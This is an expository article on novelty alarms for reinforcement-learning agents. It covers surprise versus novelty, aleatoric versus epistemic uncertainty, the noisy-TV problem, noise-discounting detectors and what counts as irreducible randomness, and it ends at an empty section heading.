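# Telling unfamiliar states from random ones: surprise, novelty and uncertainty in safety alarms for learning agents

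## What a novelty alarm is for, and the two kinds of uncertainty

A novelty alarm is a detector that runs alongside a learning agent and warns when the agent meets a situation its training did not cover. The agents discussed here use reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*). The agent can use this model to try out an action before taking it in the world.

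A designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. She trains a classifier to tell the terrains apart and uses its output in a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, which was not in the classifier's training examples, the classifier's output is arbitrary. The reward is therefore arbitrary too, and may send the robot straight in. In the simulated version, lava was absent from the training maps and made up 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally was liable to cross the lava. Another robot, which treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and planned for the worst plausible reading, kept out of the lava in the simpler versions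 of the task but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier.

An alarm is a more modest safeguard because it does not infer what the designer wanted. It marks states where nobody has checked the reward, so that the agent can stop before acting on it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists the possible responses: defer to someone else, intervene, or revert to a safe controller. Designers cannot list the dangers in advance because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes, nobody can capture the full variety of an open environment when writing the specification. ("Out-of-distribution" inputs are those unlike the training data.) Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for danger, so the cautious robot described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

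At every step, the detector computes an alarm score and compares it with a threshold, which engineers can set beforehand from ordinary runs of the agent. The same three researchers use this approach, with a policy that no longer changes, in a later paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). An agent that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would stop it 36 times an hour. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on simulated control tasks, and the best, with its threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps, also fired on about 13% of normal ones. An operator who gets that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

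### Surprise and novelty

An obvious alarm score is how badly the agent's own prediction missed. Surprise measures this as the negative logarithm, in bits, of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) calls this quantity Shannon surprise. Where the model predicts a number, squared prediction error can serve as the score, because with Gaussian noise of fixed width σ, the negative log-probability (in natural units) equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) count eighteen definitions of surprise, some of which measure how far an observation changes beliefs rather than how badly a prediction missed.

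A state or transition is novel if the agent's training did not cover it. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue that detecting novelty requires consulting a memory of past experience, whereas detecting surprise requires comparing an observation with an expectation. Either can occur without the other. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who knows that the kitchen fridge has gone for repair and so finds the empty corner new but unsurprising. Conversely, a die is not novel to someone who has thrown it a thousand times, but every throw still carries about 2.6 bits of surprise.

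Xu and colleagues also designed an experiment around the distinction. Twelve people learned to find a goal by clicking through a series of images, and after five rounds the experimenters swapped two of the images without telling anyone. The participants already knew both images, but the swap changed which image followed which click, and surprise was high at those transitions. In the model the researchers fitted to the participants' choices, novelty drove the search for the goal and surprise sped up relearning after the swap. Their measure of novelty counts only visits to states, but a safety alarm should also catch a swap like this, so the definition above covers transitions.

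Surprise fails as an alarm score wherever the world is random, because a screen of static (the "noisy TV" of the exploration literature) keeps it high indefinitely. A better detector has to distinguish between sources of uncertainty.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when one fully knows the process producing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, and the right observations would remove it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a coin. Repeated tosses remove uncertainty about how often the coin lands heads, but if the coin is fair, the next toss is still an even bet. The terms have a long history in the study of probability, but Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine-learning researchers use them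 incoherently.

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from a model with parameters θ and a probability distribution over θ, which represents what the data so far have left open. For the coin, θ is the chance of heads. Each value of θ gives its own prediction p(y | θ) for the outcome y, and the average of these is the model's overall prediction p(y). The entropy H of a prediction is the surprise one should expect on average if the prediction is right, that is, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Then:

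H[p(y)] = average over θ of H[p(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew θ. The remaining term, I(y; θ), is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which is the expected number of bits that seeing the outcome would reveal about θ. It is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it to choose which data a learner should ask for next. They interpreted it as disagreement between the predictions from different parameter settings, because it is large when the overall prediction is uncertain but each parameter setting alone gives a confident prediction.

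If a coin's bias θ is completely unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average prediction is 1/2 for heads, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the coin's entropy at each bias, averaged over all biases, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits are epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) reports the same two figures.

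If the coin then lands heads in 500 of a thousand tosses, the prediction for the next toss is still 1/2 and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But θ now almost certainly lies within a few percentage points of one half. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) gives a closed formula for the mutual information, and by that formula the epistemic part is about 0.0007 bits. With equal numbers of heads and tails, it is 0.058 bits after ten tosses, 0.007 after a hundred, and close to 0.72/n for larger numbers of tosses n.

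A different coin, from Wimmer and colleagues, has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. Its total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but here the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is the whole bit, because one toss settles the matter. The unknown coin, the well-studied coin and the trick coin all give the same forecast and the same surprise on the next toss. No score built on the forecast alone can separate them. (Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that mutual information is a good measure of ignorance, given that the trick coin scores higher than the completely unknown one.)

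### Scoring before or after the outcome

Mutual information averages over the possible outcomes, so a detector can compute it before the outcome is known. This makes it an input-only score, meaning an alarm score that needs only the current state and action. An outcome-based score also needs the outcome, because it compares what happened with what the model predicted or believed.

Mittag and colleagues include both sorts in their benchmark. Their ensemble-disagreement detector trains several predictors on resampled data and takes the variance of their predictions for the next state, without using the actual next state. Another detector draws candidate next states from an ensemble of probabilistic models and takes the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest candidate.

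An input-only score can stop the agent before it acts, whereas an outcome-based score is available only after the action, which is too late in the lava example. With a world model, an input-only score can also flag states that the model has predicted but the agent has not yet reached. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes an exploring agent that scores predicted states in this way. It outperformed a version that measured novelty only in retrospect.

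An input-only score from a frozen model can't detect when a familiar action in a familiar state begins to have new consequences, because the same inputs always produce the same score. Prediction error, on the other hand, misses unfamiliar territory where the model happens to predict well. Mittag and colleagues tried to detect such territory with an "occupancy" score, which measures how far the current state and action lie from the average of the training runs. Adding it to their main detector brought no discernible gain. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the anomalies in their tests were faults in sensing, action and dynamics, while the score was meant to catch new territory in which everything works normally.

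### Four test cases

Four simple situations bring out these differences.

| Situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| A familiar fair coin | Stay silent |
| A new coin of unknown bias | Fire, then fall silent as the agent learns the bias |
| A new state with one fixed outcome | Fire on first contact |
| A familiar coin secretly swapped for a loaded one | Fire after enough tosses to show the change |

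The familiar coin produces 1 bit of surprise per toss, however often the agent has seen it. The new coin also produces 1 bit on its first toss, so a detector has to separate the two by the epistemic part, which is 0.28 bits for the new coin and 0.0007 bits for the familiar one. The alarm should fade as the agent learns from more tosses. If the agent's model is frozen, the new coin stays unfamiliar, and the alarm should keep firing until somebody retrains the model.

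The new state with a fixed outcome could be a door that always opens onto the same room, or it could be the lava. It contains no randomness, so the agent can learn everything about it in one visit, but that visit may cause serious harm. Surprise is also unreliable here because a model may extrapolate from its training data and predict the outcome correctly by luck. The error is then small, although the reward in that state remains unchecked.

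The swapped coin is the hardest of the four to catch quickly. Suppose the replacement lands heads 90% of the time. The agent's model still gives each face a probability of 1/2, so every toss carries exactly 1 bit of surprise, just as before the swap. If the model is frozen, its epistemic score also stays at 0.0007 bits. The swap can be detected only from a run of tosses. A detector comparing "90% heads" with "fair" would gain 0.53 bits of evidence per toss on average, so it would need about 19 tosses to reach odds of a thousand to one. It would generally need more if the loading weren't known in advance.

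### Alarms and curiosity

Researchers developed most of these scores to help agents explore. When rewards are rare, an agent can learn faster if its designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Barto and colleagues point to early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others, in which the agent earned a "curiosity reward" for observations that changed its beliefs.

An alarm uses the same number for the opposite purpose, as does some work in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and tries nothing itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) turns the exploration bonus into a penalty, to keep the agent away from actions whose consequences the record does not show. The penalty has to be subtracted from the estimated value of the actions the agent might take next. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would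 have almost no effect, because the score is close to zero for every action in the record. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) uses the same scheme with a different novelty score.

A curious agent can revisit a state many times while its model keeps learning, so a poor score on the first visit does little harm. An alarm, however, often has to work the first time the agent reaches a state, using a model that has stopped learning. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector under roughly these conditions. They trained an agent, moved it to altered versions of its environment and never retrained its policy.

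Curiosity can also work with a rough ranking of states from more to less familiar, whereas an alarm needs a definite threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing a threshold requires some foreknowledge of the anomalies to come, and they replace it with an inequality between quantities from the world model. The usual alternative is to set the threshold on normal runs, as Mittag and colleagues do. This controls the rate of false alarms while conditions stay normal, but it does not control how many new situations the alarm will miss.

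## Why prediction error keeps firing on random states

A prediction can fail because the model is wrong or because the outcome is random. Training corrects only the model, so the prediction error in a random state falls to a level called the noise floor and stays there, however long training continues.

### The noise floor

Suppose that in a given state the outcome y varies around a mean m with variance σ², and the model predicts the number f. The error y − f is then the sum of a chance deviation, y − m, and the model's own mistake, m − f. Squaring this sum and averaging over the possible outcomes gives:

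E[(y − f)²] = σ² + (m − f)²

The cross term vanishes because the chance deviations average to zero. Further training moves f towards m and shrinks (m − f)², but it cannot change σ².

For a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, m is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. A model that predicts 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.26, and a perfect model still has 0.25. Only 0.01 of the 0.26 comes from the model's wrong prediction, so the error barely falls as the model improves.

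*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer version of this formula, which splits the model's part of the error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the prediction is off on average over possible training sets, and variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. The paper argues that a curious agent should seek out states where the variance is large, but that the agent observes only the total error. A novelty alarm has the same problem, because it too observes only the total.

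Surprise also has a lower limit. Expected surprise equals the entropy of the true outcome distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Training can bring the divergence to zero, but it can't reduce the entropy. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) notes that the score converges to the entropy even with infinite experience.

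For an image, the floor is summed over all the pixels. In a frame of static 84 pixels square, each pixel takes a random value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The variance of each pixel is 1/12, so the floor for the whole frame is 588. If a new door opens and turns a hundred pixels from black to white, a model that predicted no change has a squared error of only 100. A screen of static that the agent has watched for years would therefore score almost six times as high as the new door.

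Besides true randomness, a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment can keep prediction error high, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

### The noisy TV

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making an agent curious by rewarding it whenever its predictor made an error. This assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high, as he acknowledged in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he pointed out that in a partly random environment, the agent will concentrate on the parts that nobody can predict and collect rewards there, although its model cannot improve.

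Schmidhuber's main answer was to reward improvement in the predictor instead of its error. The same paper describes a "confidence module", a second network that learns how large the predictor's error usually is for each input. This is an early form of the fixes described below that predict the noise.

The image of a screen came later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise. The noise supplies endless data that are unpredictable and of no interest. By 2018 this "noisy TV" was a common thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues built a noisy TV to test it.

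They used a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward only on reaching it. Agents without a bonus for prediction error never found the goal, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could now produce unpredictable observations at any time without exploring.

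The TV slowed learning drastically, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The usual description of an agent stuck in front of the screen forever therefore slightly overstates the result.

Burda and colleagues built the TV because they had not noticed the effect in any of the games they tested, which included 48 Atari games. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found that it occurs naturally in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car moves between mazes, and the agent cannot predict when the dynamite will go off. An agent rewarded only for prediction error ends up driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite indefinitely. The researchers'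 2021 paper adds that this behaviour gets a high score, because banks sometimes reappear on top of the car. The average area of maze that the car covered fell sharply at the same time, so the score was a poor guide to how much the agent explored.

They also suggest that the noisy TV problem could arise outside games, for example if a curious warehouse robot spent its time watching another robot whose purpose it did not understand.

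Researchers still use uncorrected prediction error. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, define surprise as the squared error of a predicted next state, with nothing subtracted for noise. (They use it to choose which past experiences an agent should train on again, as well as for exploration.)

A safety alarm keeps firing while the TV is in view, but it does not draw the agent towards the TV, because the agent gets no reward for a high score.

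### Plain surprise on the four test cases

A fair coin scores 1 bit of surprise on every toss, even when it is familiar, so an alarm will fire on every toss if its threshold is below 1 bit and on none if its threshold is above 1 bit.

If the model is frozen, the loaded replacement coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, still scores 1 bit on every flip, so adding up the scores over a long run does not reveal the swap. The squared error also stays at 0.25. The swap shows up only in the signs of the errors, which squaring removes. Heads gives an error of +0.5 and tails −0.5, so the average error moves from 0 to +0.4 after the swap.

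Surprise detects changes better when the model's forecast is lopsided. Suppose the familiar coin had always landed heads 90% of the time and the model had learned this. Heads would score 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, for an average of 0.47. Swapping in a fair coin would raise the average to 1.74 bits. Swapping in a coin that lands heads 99% of the time would lower it to 0.18, and an alarm triggered only by high scores would miss the change.

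The new coin of unknown bias also starts at 1 bit. As the agent keeps learning, the average score stays at 1 bit if the coin turns out to be fair, even after the coin has become familiar, but falls if the coin is heavily loaded.

In the new state with one fixed outcome, the score depends on how the model extrapolates. If the model happens to give the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.15 bits, which is lower than the score for any toss of a fair coin.

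### How noise hides danger

An operator tired of false alarms can raise the threshold, but this also hides real changes in places where there is little noise.

Suppose an agent spends half its time in a quiet room, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half in a noisy room, where they have a standard deviation of 1. In both rooms the errors follow a bell curve around zero. The engineers set a single threshold on the size of the error to give false alarms on 1% of all steps. Ordinary errors in the quiet room almost never come near that threshold, so the false alarms come from the noisy room, where they occur on 2% of steps. This puts the threshold at about 2.33.

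Now suppose something changes in the quiet room and shifts every outcome by 1.0. This shift is ten times the normal spread in that room, but the alarm does not fire because the resulting errors are about 1.0, below the threshold of 2.33.

The remedy is to divide each error by the standard deviation that is normal for the room. A threshold of about 2.58 standard deviations then gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in either room. In the quiet room, this threshold equals an error of 0.26, so the shift sets off the alarm on practically every step. In the noisy room, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.58, so the chance of catching a shift of 1.0 on any one step drops from about 9% to about 6%.

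Squared error is equivalent to surprise only if the noise has the same width everywhere, and here it does not. A detector that uses prediction error therefore needs to account for this variation.

### Predicting only what the agent can control

One approach is to leave the noise out of what the model predicts. Burda and colleagues tested this with inverse dynamics features. A network is trained to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network's features must capture whatever the action changed, but they can omit the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. The world model then predicts only these features, so random events unrelated to the agent should not affect the error.

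The remote control defeats this method because a sudden change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so representing the change helps the network identify the action. In the maze, the TV also slowed agents that used these features. The looping agent in Bank Heist used them too.

Burda and colleagues also warn that the features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. This matters more for an alarm than for curiosity. A robot's actions don't cause a person to step into its path, so the network could learn to ignore people altogether. It could also ignore the difference between grass and lava, since it can usually infer which way the robot moved without information about the ground material.

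### Predicting the noise and discounting it

A more direct approach is to have the model predict how large its error will be. The network has two outputs for each state and action, a mean μ and a variance σ². Mavor-Parker and colleagues train theirs with a loss adapted from earlier work by Kendall and Gal. For a single number y, it is:

L = (y − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

A large σ² makes the error term small, so the network lowers its loss by predicting a high variance where its errors are large. The logarithm term grows with σ², which keeps the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. If the average squared error at some input is E, the loss is lowest at σ² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the predicted variance therefore settles at the average squared error, and the loss is the same as surprise apart from a constant and a factor of two. In practice, the network outputs log σ², which makes training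 more stable.

The network learns the size of its past errors, whatever caused them, so the predicted variance will also be high in states that are predictable in principle but too complicated for the network.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their agents aleatoric mapping agents. The curiosity reward is the squared prediction error minus the predicted variance, added up over all the components of the observation:

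reward = ‖s − μ‖² − η Σσ²

Here s is the actual next observation, and η sets how heavily the noise counts. When λ and η are both 1, the reward in a state the agent has visited often averages about zero, whether or not the state is random.

One simple test used pairs of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always the same 0, and after a 1, it was a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept producing much larger errors for the random pairs. Subtracting the predicted variance from the error made the reward about the same for both kinds of pair.

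The next tests used small grid worlds of four or six rooms. One action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values and did nothing else. The agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. The results were similar in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next game frame with random photographs. In Bank Heist, adding the variance prediction to the inverse-dynamics agent stopped the endless driving in and out.

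The settings mattered a great deal in the grid worlds. With η at 1, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the new states that agents visited for three values of λ:

| λ | New states without the TV | New states with the TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

At λ = 1, the value that fits the variance to the actual errors, the agent still got stuck at the TV. The method worked at λ = 0.1, where the predicted variance that minimizes the loss is ten times the average squared error. The researchers also cut off negative rewards at zero to compensate for predicting too much noise. Overestimating noise is workable for an exploring agent, but an alarm that did so tenfold would miss many real errors.

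Subtraction has another drawback in an alarm. In the noisy room of the earlier example, the squared error minus the variance is zero on average but varies widely from step to step. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% would require a threshold of about 4.4. The shift in the quiet room scores only about 1, so the alarm would still miss it. Because an alarm has to judge individual steps, it should divide the error by the predicted spread instead.

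Neither version helps with the swapped coin. The table gives the scores for the four cases. Heads count as 1, tails count as 0, and the frozen model predicts an even chance for all three coins.

| Situation | Surprise | Squared error minus predicted variance | Size of error divided by predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| New coin of unknown bias | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
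| New state with one fixed outcome | Depends on the model's guess | Depends on the guesses for mean and variance | Depends on the guesses for mean and variance |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

Discounting the noise keeps the alarm quiet for the familiar coin, but just as quiet for the new coin and the swapped one.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. In their example, you bet on 6 in a game with a hidden die, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but you can now work out that the die must have landed on a number from 1 to 5. Given that and the rules, the loss is exactly what you would expect. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't have reasoned this way, so how well an outcome makes sense in hindsight measures how well one understands the game.

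To turn this into a score, one network takes the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a hindsight variable Z, which stands for whatever was random. A second network is trained to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and Z. If Z were a copy of the outcome, the reconstruction would be perfect everywhere, including in states the agent knows nothing about. Jarrett and colleagues prevent this with a penalty when Z carries information about the state and action. The roll of a die does not depend on the bets, so a Z that contains only the roll incurs no penalty. A third network estimates the size of the penalty by comparing each Z with others taken from different steps.

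The curiosity reward is the reconstruction error divided by a constant, plus this penalty. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if the constant is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the divergence between the true outcome probabilities and the model's. With ideally trained networks, the reward falls to zero even in random states.

Jarrett and colleagues added the method to an existing curiosity algorithm, BYOL-Explore, and compared the two in a maze with several kinds of noise. When one of the actions filled the screen with random pixels, the original algorithm chose that action endlessly. The version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. It also reached most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore, when the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of taking the new one. The original algorithm, with no reward but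 curiosity, made almost no progress under the same conditions. When the researchers removed this source of randomness, the two did equally well. Most of these comparisons used three runs each. The hindsight version also did much better in Bank Heist, although Jarrett and colleagues judged this by game score, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found misleading for that game.

Used as an alarm, this score would not fire for the familiar coin, because Z can record which way the coin fell, which makes the reconstruction perfect. Z can record the loaded replacement's result just as well, so a frozen version would not detect the swap. It might fire if the coin landed on its edge. In a new state, whether it fires depends on how the networks behave on inputs they have never seen. The network that produces Z receives the actual outcome as input and could pass on enough detail to make the reconstruction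 accurate. The experiments do not show whether a frozen version would fire in new states, because all the networks kept learning as the agents explored.

### Comparing the outcome with samples

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) designed a detector specifically to raise an alarm when an environment starts behaving differently after training, for example because gravity changes or a sensor fails.

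The detector uses a recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN. A quantile is a value that the outcome falls below with a given probability, so the outcome falls below the 0.9 quantile nine times out of ten. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a network that can approximate every quantile of an agent's future reward. Feeding it random numbers between 0 and 1 produces random samples from the predicted distribution. Danesh and Fern adapted it to predict observations, with a separate network for each component of the observation, and added a memory of earlier observations.

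Their detector combines five such models, and each model draws eight samples. The alarm score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation. The detector adds up the scores over time, subtracting a small fixed allowance at each step, and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. This method, known as CUSUM, can pick up a small but lasting rise in the score.

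Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulated control tasks. They measured the area under the curve, which is 100 when a detector separates normal and abnormal steps perfectly and 50 when it does no better than chance. For changes to the physics, RIQN scored 0.4 to 10.4 points higher on all seven tasks than a similar network that predicted a single value. Removing RIQN's memory lowered its score on one task from 89 to 78, averaged over all types of fault.

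The samples represent the noise, but the score does not correct for it. If a familiar state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and the model is perfect, the average distance between a sample and the outcome is about 1.13σ. A model that predicted only the mean would have an average error of 0.80σ, so sampling raises the noise floor. In the two-room example, the normal score would be about 0.11 in the quiet room and 1.13 in the noisy one, and a single threshold would again depend almost entirely on the noisy room. For the fair coin, half the samples are heads and half are tails, so the score is about 0.5 on every toss, before and after the swap. Dividing the distance by the spread of the samples would correct for the difference between the two rooms but would not help with the coin.

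### When the noise estimate is a guess

Dividing the prediction error by the predicted noise works well in the two rooms because the model has plenty of data from both. In a new state, the predicted variance is as unreliable as the predicted mean, and if it is too high, the alarm doesn't fire.

Suppose the agent enters a third, unfamiliar room. Outcomes there have a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the room looks somewhat like the noisy one, so the network predicts a standard deviation of 1. If the model's prediction of the outcome is wrong by 2.0, dividing that error by the predicted standard deviation gives a score of 2, which is below the threshold of 2.58, and the alarm does not fire. If the network had predicted the correct standard deviation of 0.1, the same error would have scored 20. Whether the alarm works in an unfamiliar room therefore depends on which familiar room's spread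 the network predicts there.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable on data unlike the training set, so their method's rewards could become less reliable the further an agent moves into unfamiliar states. In their experiments, some randomness in the agent's actions helped offset misleading rewards, but this does not help an alarm that has to work on the first visit.

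*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a partial answer with a more recent exploration method. The method also rewards novelty and penalises noise, but it reduces or removes the penalty when the next few steps lead to states the agent has rarely visited, judged mainly by counting visits. Furutanpey and Dustdar have tried it only in two small grid worlds. An alarm could follow a similar rule and discount noise only in states that its training covered. It would then need a way to identify those states that does not rely on the size of the prediction error.

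## When an outcome counts as irreducibly random

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains once one fully knows the process behind an outcome. For a thrown die, full knowledge could mean knowing that each face has a one in six chance, which leaves 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the throw. It could also mean knowing how fast the die left the hand and how it was spinning, which might leave almost none. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have no precise definition, because it is unclear what counts as knowledge and what counts as reducible. An alarm that discounts randomness therefore depends on what its designers count as random.

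### A die, the weather, a generator and a cipher

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use coin flipping as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. They write that extra information would not help anyone predict the outcome except Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the position and motion of every particle. High-speed film of a die leaving the hand would supply a little of this knowledge, and a computer could in principle use it to work out how the die will land. The model would have to simulate the bounces accurately, and the computer would have to finish before the die stopped. A larger model or a faster computer would not help without the film, because the record of past throws does not contain the necessary information. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic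 Uncertainty Classifications*, a report on nuclear reactor safety, write more generally that outside quantum physics, calling uncertainty irreducible is more a matter of practicality than of principle.

All three improvements help with forecasting the weather. Better instruments reduce the error in the starting conditions, better models leave out less of the physics, and more computation allows a finer grid. Forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow rapidly. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial error would add two days to the forecast, and adding ten days would require an initial error 32 times smaller. In practice the gains are smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Estimates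 have usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Better forecasting could therefore remove some of the uncertainty about rain in three days' time, but any forecaster has to treat rain on a given day next year as a matter of chance.

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce every output. A better sensor makes no difference if the agent already sees the outputs exactly. A larger model or more computation may help, depending on the generator. An observer who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, which is common in scientific software, can calculate all the rest. A cryptographic generator with a 128-bit seed is designed to prevent this. Trying every seed at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years.

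The usual formulas for uncertainty leave out the computation needed to make a prediction. After 200 bits of output from the cryptographic generator, almost certainly only one seed fits, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the next bit. A real predictor would still have a full bit of uncertainty. Simulated environments normally take their randomness from pseudorandom generators, so even the noisy TV in a simulated maze is, strictly speaking, predictable from its hidden seed.

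An encrypted signal looks like static to anyone without the key. A better antenna does not help, and neither does a larger model unless the cipher can be broken. More computation helps only if it can find the key. With a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, even unlimited computation fails because every message of that length remains possible. Someone who can ask the sender for the key can still easily remove the uncertainty and read the message. An alarm that treats the signal as familiar noise also cannot detect when the messages change.

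### Randomness relative to a model

In the engineering paper *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (or aleatoric) if not. The distinction therefore depends on the modeller. They consider it useful because it shows which uncertainties more work could reduce.

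The division also affects the risk of several failures at once, because events that share an unknown cause are not independent. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If the coin's bias is completely unknown, the chance is 1 in 11, because the same bias applies to all ten tosses.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman express the dependence on the model more formally. A learning problem has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outcomes, a set of hypotheses the learner can consider, and a probability distribution that generates the data. If all four are fixed, more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. But suppose two classes of object overlap on the one feature the learner measures, so that the class of an object in the overlap is a matter of chance. If the learner measures a second feature and the classes then separate completely, the aleatoric uncertainty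 there disappears.

With the extra feature, the learner has to fit a more complicated model, which takes more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. For an alarm, this means that a new sensor can make a familiar situation unfamiliar. A robot that has watched a thousand throws of a die can estimate the odds well. If its engineers then add the high-speed camera, the robot has not yet learned how the die's motion determines the result, so a good epistemic score should rise.

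Simplifying a model makes more of its uncertainty count as aleatory (random) and less as epistemic. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* describes this in earthquake hazard analysis, where the aleatory part is the variability due to effects that the model leaves out. A crude world model likewise treats much of what it cannot represent as noise, so an alarm that discounts noise will discount that too.

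The labels can matter even when the overall forecast stays the same. Unwin and colleagues moved uncertain inputs from one category to the other in a model of the pressure at which cracked reactor welds give way. They compared results that a decision-maker might use, such as the spread of average failure pressures, and concluded that these would generally not be robust to the change of labels.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that we can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses only if we assume it stays the same coin. If someone may replace it at any moment, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult. The familiar coin's epistemic score of 0.0007 bits is therefore correct only if the coin has not been swapped.

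### Starting from the decision

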